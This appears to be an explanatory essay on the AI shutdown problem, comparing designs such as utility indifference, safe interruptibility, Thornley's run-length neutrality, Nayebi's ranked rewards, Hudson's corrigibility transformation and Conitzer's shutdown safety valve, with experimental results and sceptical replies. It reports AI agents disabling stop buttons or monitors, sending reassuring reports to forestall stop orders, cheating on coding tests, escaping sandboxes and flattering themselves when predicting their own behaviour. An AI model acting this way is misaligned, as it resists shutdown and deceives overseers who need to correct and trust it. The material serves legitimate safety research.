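Suppose that finishing the database move is worth 10 to the freight company's agent and being stopped is worth 0. There is a 50% chance that the engineer will press a stop button, and the agent can disable the button, which reduces its total by 1. Leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5 on average, and disabling it is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it. If the designers make being stopped worth 10 as well, leaving the button alone is worth 10 and disabling it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone.

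The payment is only a number in the formula the agent uses to score outcomes, but it has to be accurate. With a payment of 7, leaving the button alone would be worth 8.5, and the agent would disable it. With a payment of 12, leaving it alone would be worth 11, but an agent that could press the button itself would get 11.5, even after a deduction of 0.5 for pressing it. Armstrong's design therefore adjusts the payment so that the agent always expects the same score from stopping as from continuing.

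An agent given exactly the right compensating reward has no reason to disable the button, but also no reason to keep it working. Suppose deleting the program behind the button would free some disk space and speed up the move, a gain worth 0.01. Deleting the program is then worth 10.01 and leaving it is worth 10, so the agent deletes it. Soares and colleagues' third demand requires the agent to repair a broken button or report the fault, but this agent wouldn't give up even 0.01 to do either.

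The agent also doesn't prepare for being stopped. Its reward for stopping always matches what it would have received by continuing, so it plans as if nobody will ever press the button. Suppose that copying each record before deleting the original would slow the move enough to reduce the agent's reward by 0.1, and would help only if someone stopped the move halfway. The agent expects a reward of 9.9 if it copies first and 10 if it doesn't, so it doesn't. If the engineer then ordered it to stop halfway, it would obey and leave thousands of records in neither database.

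### Learning that interruptions don't distort

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Armstrong addressed a different problem, which arises with reinforcement learning agents. Such an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and learns which actions bring the most reward. If people often interrupt the agent, the interruptions affect what it learns.

Suppose a freight company trains a warehouse robot that earns a reward of 6 for sorting parcels indoors and 10 for fetching parcels from the yard. Half the time, staff turn the robot back at the yard door because a lorry is reversing, and it earns nothing. Going to the door therefore earns 5 on average, so the robot may learn to stay indoors, although the staff want it in the yard whenever the yard is clear. If there is a second, unwatched door, the robot may learn to use that one.

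*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes Orseau and Armstrong's question as how to design agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions". In their solution, an interruption replaces the agent's action with another. For example, if staff make a robot turn back, the robot records the result as though it had chosen to turn back. Whether this distorts its learning depends on the learning algorithm.

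The Q-learning algorithm scores each situation by the best action available there, regardless of what the robot did next. The robot learns from uninterrupted trips that continuing into the yard earns 10, and from interrupted ones that turning back earns nothing, so it scores the door at 10 and keeps going there. Another algorithm, Sarsa, scores the door by what the robot did next, including the times the staff forced it back, and arrives at 5. Interruptions also distort policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust an agent's behaviour towards what has earned more reward. A simple modification sometimes fixes the affected algorithms.

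Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if the behaviour it learns under interruption still approaches the best behaviour for a world without interruptions. Q-learning meets this definition only if the agent explores enough. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that people therefore can't interrupt the agent all the time while it is learning. For example, a robot that staff turned back on every trip to a yard would never learn how useful it was to go there. The chance of an interruption can still rise towards certainty later.

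The result covers what an agent learns from repeated interruptions, but not what an agent that understands the button might infer. Hudson objects that the result requires a description of the world that leaves out the agent and the shutdown signals. A language-model agent that can read the documentation of its own stop mechanism doesn't fit that description. Developers also tend to train language models with policy-gradient methods, which interruptions do distort.

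### Why exact indifference is rare

Utility indifference needs a precisely calculated payment, and this turns out to be a symptom of a general difficulty. The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes it in *The shutdown problem*. According to Thornley (2024), the problem is to design an agent that meets three conditions:

1. It shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing of the button.
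3. It otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Thornley proved that agents satisfying some ordinary-looking assumptions will often fail the second condition. In the first theorem, as Thorstad (2026) sets it out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and will reliably try to cause a press if it prefers what it expects to happen after one.

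The theorem makes six assumptions about the agent. Its ranking of two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. It prefers a higher chance of a better result. It doesn't mind if probability moves between results it ranks exactly equal. It plans by predicting its own later choices. It cares about the results of interfering with the button, but not about the interference itself.

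The sixth assumption is the easiest to reject, because developers could train an agent to dislike interfering with shutdown. Thornley doubts that such training would be reliable, because the agent would have to learn that it may avoid shutdown by satisfying its user but not by manipulating her, a distinction that depends on what people want.

*The Shutdown Problem* adds that a more patient agent will give up more to manipulate its shutdown button. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants agents to handle longer tasks, which require patience.

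An agent that valued the two outcomes exactly equally would leave the button alone, but any small change would make it prefer one of them, as the 0.01 of disk space did. This assumes that the agent's preferences are complete, which means roughly that if it has no preference between two options, a slight improvement to either one creates a preference. People's preferences aren't always like that. In Thornley's example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, even though they always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint.

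### Comparing only runs of equal length

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences between trajectories of the same length but none between trajectories of different lengths, however good or bad the trajectories are. A trajectory is everything an agent does and encounters, in order, until it shuts down. "Preference" here refers only to behaviour, so an agent prefers one option to another if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random.

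This might seem to produce an agent that resists shutdown at random. But a competent agent is never certain how long it will last. Whether it resists or not, it gives some probability to stopping early and some to stopping late, so its real choice is between two sets of chances that cover the same lengths. Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips:

| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
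|---|---|---|
| Stops after step 1 | 1 paperclip (90% chance) | 0 paperclips (10% chance) |
| Stops after step 2 | 3 paperclips (10% chance) | 2 paperclips (90% chance) |
| Average | 1.2 paperclips | 1.8 paperclips |

Resisting shutdown loses the agent one paperclip but makes a longer run much more likely, so an agent that maximised its average number of paperclips would resist. Thornley's agent compares the two options separately for stopping early and stopping late. Allowing shutdown gives more paperclips in both cases, so the agent always allows it. Thornley calls this neutrality, meaning that the agent never accepts a loss to change how long it is likely to run.

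The proof of neutrality needs a further assumption, that an agent with no preference between several outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds. For example, someone who likes every flavour on a prize wheel equally wouldn't bribe the shopkeeper to bias the spin. To conclude that a neutral agent never resists shutdown, Thornley also assumes that resisting always requires the agent to give something up. Thornley thinks this is nearly always true, because time and computing power used for resistance can't go towards the agent's goal.

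An agent that treats its own survival as a sign of strength is an exception. If it resisted and was still running at step 2, it might conclude that it was powerful enough to make 10 paperclips at that step. Resisting would then be worse in the first row and better in the second, so neutrality wouldn't determine whether it resists. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving with little effort is even stronger evidence of power. In a worked example, resistance raises its chance of reaching step 2 only from 10% to 10.01%.

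Hudson objects that a neutral agent ignores how likely it is to run for each possible length of time. In Thornley's full proposal, the agent adds up its results for each length, weighting them equally, so a one-in-a-million chance of continuing counts as much as the near-certainty of stopping. Suppose the engineer has ordered a stop, and the agent can spend its last minute either tidying up, worth 1 if it stops, or preparing its next task, worth 3 if it keeps running. The agent doesn't resist her order, but it prepares the next task when she needs it to tidy up.

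An agent that noticed the gap in its preferences might also want to close it, because the gap could lead it to make bad trades. Someone holding mint ice cream with chocolate chips could swap it for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, which they like less than what they started with. Thornley replies that an agent can avoid such sequences by making a plan and keeping to it, so it doesn't need to complete its preferences.

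### Training and testing neutral agents

To train neutrality, Thornley's group gives an agent the same task many times in a row and reduces its reward for repeating a trajectory length. In their experiments the agent collects coins, and the reward for each coin is

*λ*^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*.

Here *c* is the coin's value, and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. The agent is on run *i* of the series, has already chosen that length *n* times, and has *k* lengths to choose from. The number *λ* is between 0 and 1.

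If *λ* = 0.9 and each run is either short or long, then after three short runs and one long one, coins in another short run earn 0.9 times the basic reward, and coins in a long run earn about 1.11 times. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent can't see or remember its earlier choices, so its best strategy is to choose each length half the time and then collect as much as it can.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tried this on simple agents in gridworlds, small mazes made of squares. The agents learned to choose their run length at random and to collect coins effectively. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and language models.

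*Towards shutdownable agents*, the group's write-up on LessWrong, describes mazes in which the agent shuts down after a set number of steps unless it walks over a button that delays shutdown. The group trained neural networks with two common algorithms and tested them in mazes they hadn't seen. On a scale where always choosing the same length scores 0 and choosing evenly between two lengths scores 1, the networks scored 0.75 and 0.77, about the same as an agent that chose one length 79% of the time. The networks also collected 11% and 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length than networks with an ordinary reward, possibly because random choices kept them from memorising the training mazes.

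The language models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which are small by current standards. Each of the 2,048 training prompts described a task and offered a good and a bad option for each of two run lengths, short and long. Before training, Qwen chose the long runs with an average probability of 99.5% and Llama with 78.9%. On 500 new prompts after training, the averages were 48.7% and 50.2%, and both models almost never chose a bad option.

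The group then gave the models another 500 prompts with a kind of choice that the training hadn't covered. As in Thornley's paperclip table, a model could raise its average score by accepting a lower score at each length in exchange for a higher chance of a longer run.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen: average probability of paying | 62.0% | 29.7% |
| Llama: average probability of paying | 41.8% | 22.7% |
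| Qwen: prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama: prompts where paying was the likeliest choice | 53.0% | 0.0% |

Control prompts tested whether the models had simply learned to avoid interfering with shutdown. Qwen still tended to delay shutdown when doing so improved the score at each length, as a neutral agent should. Llama became reluctant to delay it even in those cases. In an earlier experiment, a smaller Llama model chose to influence a human overseer 47% of the time after training, down from 91%.

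These results support Thornley's prediction that choosing randomly between lengths leads to neutrality, but a fully neutral model would never make a sacrifice to change how long it runs. Suppose an agent picks its actions according to these probabilities and faces ten independent choices of this kind during a nine-hour job. If it has a 30% chance of making the sacrifice each time, it has a 97% chance of doing so at least once. It would do much better if its software always took the most likely option. The models also only answered multiple-choice questions that stated the scores, whereas the freight company's agent would have to recognise for itself that an action affected how long it would run.

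The method is meant to protect people from agents whose other training has gone wrong, so it helps only if neutrality is easier to train than good goals. Thornley argues that it is, because a run's length is easy to measure and the rule is simple, but the group hasn't yet tested this.

### Ranking the agent's aims

Neutrality and the two older designs say nothing about honesty. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes this complaint about utility indifference and safe interruptibility, and adds that neither ensures that an agent's successors will accept shutdown. Nayebi proposes giving the agent five separate rewards in order of priority:

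1. deferring to the human, by waiting for permission to act
2. keeping the off switch usable
3. telling the truth
4. avoiding actions that close off future options
5. doing the task.

The rewards' weights are far enough apart that the task can never outweigh deference. Weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 meet Nayebi's conditions if the task reward stays between −1 and 1 and irreversible actions take the full penalty. An agent that acts without waiting then loses 14 points on the first reward, going from +7 to −7, and can gain at most 2 on the task.

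Nayebi uses an impossibility result to argue for separate rewards. The result covers environments with three features: the agent receives no reward after shutdown, some disasters mistakenly earn a positive reward, and the agent can tamper with its reward so that every later step gives more than twice the normal maximum. No single reward that an agent adds up over time can make it fully corrigible in all such environments, because in such a disaster it gets more reward by continuing than by shutting down, and even more by tampering.

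Much of this conclusion comes from how the environments are set up. Shutdown always earns zero reward in them, which rules out a compensating reward like Armstrong's. The result also covers only agents that value future rewards, so an agent that responds only to its immediate reward could be an exception.

Nayebi proves that in a single round of a game like the off-switch game, the ranked agent waits for permission, keeps the switch usable and tells the truth. It does so even if the human often makes mistakes, unlike an agent that defers because it is unsure of its goal. The proof extends to many rounds and to agents that create other agents.

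Real agents would learn approximate versions of the five rewards, so Nayebi also calculates how errors affect the guarantee. With the weights above, the total score covers a range of 32 points. If the learned score is never wrong by more than 0.01, and the agent's plan falls short of the best one by at most 0.01, the chance of a safety failure in one round is at most

(0.01 + 4 × 0.01) × (1 + 1/3 + 1) ≈ 0.12.

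The true chance may be far lower than 12%, but even very accurate learning gives a fairly loose guarantee. The guarantee also requires the learning to be accurate in every situation, including the unfamiliar ones where learned rewards are most likely to be wrong.

The cap on the task reward matters too. If the reward could reach 10 instead of 1, the agent could gain up to 20 points by ignoring the engineer, which would outweigh the 14-point loss. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for a stricter ranking, in which no amount of a lower aim can make up for a loss on a higher one. This would remove the need for a cap, but the agent would still have to learn the highest aim correctly.

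### Rewarding the agent as if it could refuse

Hudson's corrigibility transformation keeps the agent's original goal but changes how the agent is rewarded. It first lets the agent refuse, without penalty, any stop order or change of goal that arrives through an official channel, so the agent has no reason to give up anything to disable the shutdown button. It then rewards each action according to what the agent predicts it would achieve if it refused, even when it accepts, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

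The opening example, with a bonus of 0.1, shows the effect:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone and refuse a stop | 10 | 10 |
| Leave the button alone and accept a stop | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the button and refuse a stop | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the button and accept a stop | 9 | 9.1 |

The agent receives its reward as soon as it chooses an action, and nothing later counts toward its objective. It has no reason, then, to protect its goal for later use. It still predicts future events, so it can plan a nine-hour move as well as before.

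Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that doesn't include its own preservation. Until someone sends an order to stop or change, the agent does as well as it would have with the original goal. This assumes that the world, including people, responds to the agent's actions the same way whichever goal it has. The transformed agent also accepts orders that interrupt an action halfway through. An extension covers agents that the transformed agent creates, but only if designers can list the actions that would create an incorrigible one. Hudson leaves a full definition of those actions to others.

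When Hudson gave three language models the transformed goal in their instructions, their average rate of disabling a monitor fell from 73% to 1%. They still cheated about 92% of the time on coding tests that they couldn't pass honestly. This was intended, since the transformation changes only how an agent responds to correction.

The transformed agent also deletes the button's program, because doing so raises the predicted value of the work from 10 to 10.01. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent a shutdown as an unintended side effect.

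The option to refuse also creates a risk. A company that left it in a working agent would be relying on training to ensure that the agent never used it. If the training failed, the agent could refuse the engineer's order without penalty.

### Making shutdown the goal

The remaining design abandons Thornley's second condition and makes shutdown the agent's goal. People control access to the shutdown button, so the agent does useful work so that it will be shut down. Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter suggested this in 2016, and Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson developed it in 2025.

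In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026), the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer turns the idea into a safety valve. The agent's first goal is to shut down, and its second is to be helpful. It runs inside two barriers, one within the other, with an off switch between them. The outer barrier is as strong as possible, while the inner one is just strong enough that any agent able to get through it would be worryingly capable. A weaker agent can't reach the switch, so it works on being helpful, while a stronger one gets through the inner barrier and turns itself off.

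The freight company could put a file on a computer that its agent should never be able to reach, and tell the agent that opening the file will end its job. An agent that gained access to that computer would open the file and shut down, without anyone having to notice the break-in or decide what to do about it. Companies already set traps to detect intruders, who try to avoid them, but this agent would look for the trap.

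Conitzer doesn't claim to have proved that the valve is safe, or even that adding it to other protections can never do harm. An agent that wants to shut down might do something drastic to make people stop it, or create other agents to make sure it stays off. The design therefore works only if every dangerous ability gives the agent a quick way to the switch. If it can manipulate the engineer but can't open the file, it has a reason to manipulate her. Training could also interfere, because an agent that has learned to complete every objective it receives might put off shutting down until it had finished its second one.

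People may also defeat the valve. If the company's agent keeps shutting down instead of moving records, the company will be tempted to strengthen the inner barrier and restart it. Doing this repeatedly would leave the company with a very capable agent whose goal is to shut down but which is unable to do so.

### What each design needs from the switch

These designs change what the agent has reason to do, but none can stop an agent whose training didn't work. They also assume that a stop order has some effect, so each needs a working switch. An external switch is the natural choice, and what it must do differs from design to design.

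| Design | What it needs from the switch |
|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Protection from damage during the agent's ordinary work |
| Safe interruptibility | The power to replace the agent's actions with others |
| Neutrality about run length | Several switches in different places |
| Ranked rewards | A person who uses the switch when she should, and a separate stop in case someone alters the agent |
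| Corrigibility transformation | An official channel that always costs something to disrupt |
| Shutdown as the goal | A button that ends the agent completely |

Thornley asks for several switches because a neutral agent could still block one by accident, for example by building a paperclip factory on the most convenient site when the only shutdown button is there. The agent wouldn't choose a site in order to block a switch, so it is unlikely to block several scattered ones. Neutrality alone doesn't prevent an agent from creating others that resist shutdown. Exact copies would be neutral too, and Thornley expects people to notice if the agent trains a different kind, because a neutral agent wouldn't use resources to hide the work. The switches would still have to be able to shut down any agents it created.

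An agent with ranked rewards needs a separate stop mechanism because of another of Nayebi's results. If an intruder can rewrite the agent in any way, no general procedure can determine whether the altered agent will ever violate corrigibility. Nayebi shows that people can check its behaviour over a limited number of steps, but beyond that they need a way to stop it that doesn't depend on its rewards.

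Conitzer's button has to shut the agent down completely, because an agent still running after pressing it might press it thousands more times or gather resources to make sure the press had worked. Cutting off the model's output wouldn't be enough if the agent's scripts could keep running without it.

The freight company would also have to check that the switch works, because an agent that is merely indifferent to being stopped has no reason to tell the engineer if the switch is broken.

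## The case that the shutdown problem is overstated

Building an agent that is indifferent to shutdown is worthwhile only if ordinary agents would resist shutdown when it mattered. Thorstad argues that nobody has yet given good reason to expect that they would. He doesn't dispute that some current models resist shutdown in some situations, or that future ones may, but he thinks the inference from such resistance to catastrophe depends on premises that need their own defence.

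### The claim in dispute

When people warn that AI could cause human extinction, a natural reply is that someone could switch the system off. The usual answer is that this may be hard. According to Thorstad, that answer works only if it is difficult to design an agent that

1. shuts down on request when its actions would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad and permanent
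2. doesn't try to prevent such requests in those circumstances
3. otherwise pursues its goals competently.

Thornley's version of the problem is broader. It covers every press of a shutdown button and also requires that the agent not cause a press. Thorstad drops the requirement not to cause a press because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe perhaps ought to encourage people to stop it.

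The narrower claim is harder to establish, but refuting it wouldn't rule out less severe shutdown problems. The freight company's agent can't end humanity, but if it ignores the engineer and deletes another 10,000 records, the company has a shutdown problem, whether or not Thorstad's catastrophic cases could happen.

### What the argument from goals leaves out

According to the instrumental argument, staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Thorstad replies that an agent may have several goals, and something that helps with one can hinder another.

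Suppose the freight company's agent values finishing the move at 10 and respecting the company's wishes at 20. Disabling the watchdog would raise its chance of finishing from 90% to 100%, which is worth 1, but it would lose the 20 from respecting the company's wishes. The agent would disable the watchdog only if it valued respecting those wishes at less than 1. Anyone who predicts resistance therefore has to say what else the agent values and how much.

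The prediction also has to hold when the agent's actions would lead to catastrophe, and a catastrophe would be terrible for most goals that involve people. Thorstad concludes that the argument needs a strong extra premise, which is that the agent either gives no weight to human welfare and wishes or gives more weight to something else.

Thornley gave four reasons in 2025 why training might produce such an agent. Developers might reward the wrong behaviour. The agent might learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards. Nobody can check which lesson it learned. The agent might also start working against its developers partway through training. These reasons make the premise plausible, but they don't show how likely it is.

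Thorstad's premise also leaves out the possibility that an agent cares about people but does not believe its plan will hurt them. The freight company's agent might fully respect the company's wishes and still delete the wrong records because its list of what it has copied is wrong. Whether such an agent can be stopped depends on how it responds when someone tells it that it is wrong.

### The dog that drops it when told

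Thorstad describes walking his dog, which picks up something disgusting. He tells the dog to drop it, and the dog does. The dog has an unconditional preference for eating the thing and a conditional preference for dropping it if told to.

Thornley proved that agents of a certain kind will usually try to influence their shutdown button. His theorem describes unconditional preferences, so Thorstad thinks it misses the case that matters, in which someone has asked the agent to stop. Thorstad adds an earlier step to the model, in which a person may ask the agent to stop before it decides what to do about the button. The request can change that decision in two ways.

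It can change what the agent believes. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its plan is disastrous, which would score −500. Otherwise the plan scores 10, and stopping scores 0. Continuing is then worth 4.9 on average. The engineer would order a stop in 90% of the disastrous cases and 5% of the harmless ones, so after an order the chance of disaster is

(0.01 × 0.9) ÷ (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 15%.

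Continuing is now worth about −68, so the agent prefers to be shut down. This agent can still satisfy all of Thornley's assumptions.

An agent that cares about people's wishes may also prefer obeying a shutdown order to defying it, even if everything else turns out the same. Such a preference conflicts with Thornley's sixth assumption, that the agent cares about the results of interfering with the shutdown button but not about the interference itself.

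Thornley defends that assumption by arguing that a dislike of interfering would be hard to train. Thorstad answers that developers would need to train it specially only if the agent were already inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore pleas to stop. He considers it a much smaller failure to build an agent that doesn't always do what people want, and gives the example of his dog, which doesn't always do what he wants but won't eat him.

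Thorstad acknowledges that the argument from belief is the reasoning behind the off-switch game. Both fail if a bug makes the agent far too sure that its plan is harmless, because a shutdown order then barely changes the agent's estimate and it carries on.

A more serious difficulty is that the dog example covers only what happens after a command is given. An agent that always obeys may still learn to prevent the command, just as a dog may learn to hide its find before anyone looks. Suppose the agent scores 10 for finishing without an order to stop, 4 for stopping when told and 0 for defying an order. It will always obey. But if there is a 50% chance that the engineer will order a stop, its average score is 7. If it can prevent the order by sending her a reassuring report, and loses 1 point for doing so, it scores 9, so it sends the report.

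Thorstad's second condition rules this out, but in his model the request comes before the agent's choice, so the model doesn't show that an obedient agent would meet the condition. He could reply that an agent with real respect for people wouldn't keep them uninformed. That may be true, but it requires much more than the dog has shown, and most dog owners also use a lead. It is also close to what Soares and colleagues demanded of a corrigible agent.

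### Whether good behaviour carries over

Another argument that agents would resist shutdown is based on how they learn. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) considers an agent in a situation unlike any it met in training. Training has fixed how the agent values familiar situations but not how it values new ones.

Suppose an agent values being shut down at 5 and each visit to some other new state at 1, and it can make the equivalent of three visits. It prefers shutdown, because the visits are worth only 3 in total. If the two values are swapped, shutdown is worth 1 and the visits are worth 15, so the agent keeps going. If the agent is patient enough, a swap like this turns any set of values that favours shutdown into one that doesn't. With nine such states to swap, each set that favours shutdown has nine counterparts that don't. If training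 is equally likely to produce any of these sets, the agent will favour shutdown at most 10% of the time.

Thorstad rejects the assumption that they are equally likely. Someone who finds an unattended pet albino snake for the first time will normally walk away, and adding more bad options, such as using it to scare children, hardly changes that. Similarly, a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one. His companion paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), makes a related objection to an earlier theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, arguing that what an agent would do under most rearrangements of its values is little evidence of what it will do with the values it has.

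Thorstad is right that the 10% figure means little for a language model. But even without it, we still need to know which behavior learned in training will generalize. If the freight company's agent trained on 10,000 moves without interruption, "finish the move" may generalize better than "stop when told". Thorstad accepts that developers might do well to include more shutdown requests in training.

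The snake's colour is also irrelevant to whether stealing it is wrong, but something relevant has changed when an agent can defeat its shutdown switch for the first time. Until then, an agent that accepted being stopped would have behaved the same way as one that had no choice.

### What the remedies cost

Thorstad also argues that fear of agents that resist shutdown has led researchers to propose remedies with a high "safety tax" (performance given up for safety). His example is Thornley's neutral agent, which has no preference between runs of different lengths.

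He compares a neutral agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes: either you will go to jail or you won't, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money, so you shouldn't pay. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise does its best for each length of run and ignores that it could choose a longer one.

In the mazes that Cullen and colleagues used for training, an agent could walk over a button to get more time. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields two. An ordinary agent always takes the long run, while a neutral agent chooses at random and averages 1.5 coins. If the long run yields 100 coins, the neutral agent averages 50.5. Thorstad points out that the number of coins lost has no upper limit. The share lost is at most half when there are two lengths, but with ten equally likely lengths and almost all the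 coins in the longest run, the agent would lose about 90%.

Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness leaves this out. They accept the loss deliberately, because an agent that always chose the longer run would have the preference that might lead it to resist shutdown.

In real work, every action leaves some chance of shutdown at each possible time. Thornley expects a neutral agent in that situation to act as though it were certain that it couldn't affect when it was shut down, rather than choose at random. Thornley argues that such an agent can still be useful, for example by working to increase the user's bank balance.

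This reduces the loss but doesn't remove it. Suppose the freight company's job ends after 30 minutes unless someone asks for more time, and asking takes the agent a minute. That minute makes the agent's results slightly worse however long it runs, so a neutral agent doesn't ask, and a nine-hour move ends after half an hour. If a separate program asks for the extra time instead, the company loses nothing. Thorstad's objection is therefore strongest for agents that have to keep themselves running, and weak where people or other software decide how long an agent runs.

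Thorstad works out the drawbacks of this design only, and not every design shares them. Hudson's transformed agent performs as well as the original until someone sends an order. Nayebi's ranked agent waits for permission to act, which could be very slow. If a person took ten seconds to approve each of 5,000 commands, the approvals alone would take almost 14 hours.

Whether a design is worth its cost depends on the risk it reduces. If it costs the freight company £50,000 a year and could prevent a £10 million loss, it pays for itself by reducing the yearly chance of that loss by half a percentage point. Weak evidence that the system would resist shutdown may be enough to justify that expense. The sceptic can fairly reply that people could justify almost any expense by naming a large enough disaster, so supporters of the design still need evidence for the probability. They also have to show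 that a cheaper measure, such as a better switch, wouldn't do the same job.

### Bad engineering or resistant agents

Some security specialists are sceptical for a different reason. Gary McGraw, who heads the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), says that AI companies mislead people by describing models in human terms, as though they escape or lie. He attributes any harm to how people built and deployed the system. The Indian Express (2026) reports that he called the sandbox in the July breach of Hugging Face "very badly engineered".

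Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, agrees. The AI Now Institute, where she works, quotes her as saying that "very basic engineering practices" could have prevented the incident. She adds that talk of autonomy or intent lets OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its models look powerful.

This is an argument for external controls from people who reject the theory that agents will resist shutdown. If the harm comes from poor construction, the remedy is a better barrier and a stop that the agent can't reach. These controls are useful even if the agent doesn't want to cause harm.

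An agent that tries many actions may find a gap in its sandbox without wanting to escape. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, writes in Fortune (2026) that the agents broke out while pursuing a high score on a test. She says people had long expected this behaviour, and that the best scientists and engineers still don't know how to prevent it.

McGraw and Toner can both be right, because McGraw's point is about the chance that an escape attempt succeeds and Toner's is about the chance that an agent makes one. If an agent tries to escape in 40% of faulty runs, it escapes in 36% of those runs when 90% of attempts succeed, but in only 0.4% when 1% succeed. Good engineering could therefore prevent most of the harm even if Toner's problem remains unsolved. But engineers would have to design for an agent that searches for gaps, which is harder than designing for accidents.

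It is harder to judge whether basic practices would have been enough. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens says that outsiders lack the details to verify the companies' accounts. His research group published a paper in 2025 on new hardware and software to make sandboxes harder to escape. If strong containment still needs such inventions, neglect of the basics is only part of the explanation.

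### What would change a sceptic's mind

Every sandbox that an agent escapes had a flaw, so someone can blame any breach on bad engineering. To make McGraw's claim testable, independent engineers would have to inspect a sandbox and judge it sound before anyone used it. A later breach of that sandbox would be evidence against his claim, and a long record of such sandboxes holding against capable agents would be evidence for it. The inspection would require the kind of disclosure he wants regulators to demand, including how companies build and test their systems.

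Thorstad considers the experiments so far too narrow, since the leading study used one task with nothing serious at stake. The evidence would be stronger if models from several companies resisted clear, well-justified shutdown requests across many tasks, when obeying would prevent serious harm. *ShutdownMod* (2026) widens the range of tasks by inserting shutdown requests into existing tests of coding and command-line work. Some of its runs give no proof of who sent the request, so refusing in those runs could be sensible caution. Researchers can also only simulate an existential catastrophe, and a model that recognises the simulation may behave differently.

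Obedience in tests would vindicate the sceptic only if the other side expected something else. Both sides expect an agent to obey when resistance is hopeless. Suppose instead that the agent believes it could defeat the switch unnoticed, and that a sceptic expects resistance 1% of the time while an opponent expects it 30% of the time. Ten independent runs without resistance would then favour the sceptic by

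0.99¹⁰ ÷ 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 32 to 1.

If the agent suspects a test, however, the opponent also expects it to obey, so the ten runs provide almost no evidence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests. Even if a model behaves honestly in a test, the result may not generalise. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, says it is difficult to learn much beyond the settings tested.

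McGraw doesn't trust good scores either. In a press release from BIML (2026), he calls penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, a "badness-ometer" whose best possible reading is "who knows?", and he thinks benchmark scores for AI security are worse. BIML wants more research on observing what happens inside models. If that research made it possible to read how much weight a model gives to people's wishes, both sides could check the premise that Thorstad says is missing.

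## What an AI's own assurance that it will stop is worth

Nobody can yet measure directly how much weight a model gives to a stop order, so a company has to rely on less direct evidence. The freight company asks its agent before the move whether it will stop when told, and the agent says yes. The company may also have seen the agent stop when asked on earlier jobs, or have asked it to check its own code for anything that would keep it running. A promise, a record of obedience and a self-check can each be mistaken for an assurance that the agent will stop, but they fail for different reasons.

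### What a promise tells the company

A promise is evidence only if agents that will stop and agents that won't give different answers. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent would ignore a stop order. Agents that would comply say yes 99% of the time when asked, and agents that wouldn't comply say yes 95% of the time. After a yes, the chance that the agent would ignore the order is

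(0.1 × 0.95) ÷ (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 9.6%.

The promise has hardly changed anything. A no would raise the chance to about 36%, so the question is still worth asking.

An agent might honestly say that it will stop when told to, and then not stop. Developers train models to give acceptable answers, and a model trained on something like Anthropic's constitution will probably say that it accepts shutdown, whether or not the training also changed what it does. The agent also answers before the job starts, when it has no unfinished work, and it may be wrong about what it will do once it is partway through.

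Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, measured how well models predict their own behaviour. They ran nine models, three of them both with and without extra reasoning, on nine existing tests of behaviours such as lying under pressure and cheating. In one test, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user pushed back, and asked the model to predict those rates. One model wrongly predicted that it would never do so in any subject.

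The table gives average correlations between predicted and actual behaviour. Zero means no relationship, and 1 means a perfect one.

| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model predicts its own behaviour from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model also sees some of its own past results | 0.19 |
| A different model sees the same past results | 0.28 |
| The model sees the exact test questions and predicts its own behaviour | 0.24 |
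| The model sees the same questions and predicts what capable AI agents in general would do | 0.28 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

The models' predictions seem to reflect roughly how AI assistants behave, but little about how each model differs from other assistants. Asking a model about itself mostly made the answer more flattering. When a high rate of a behavior was harmful, models working from a description predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for capable agents in general. The largest models were not detectably better than the small ones at predicting their own behavior.

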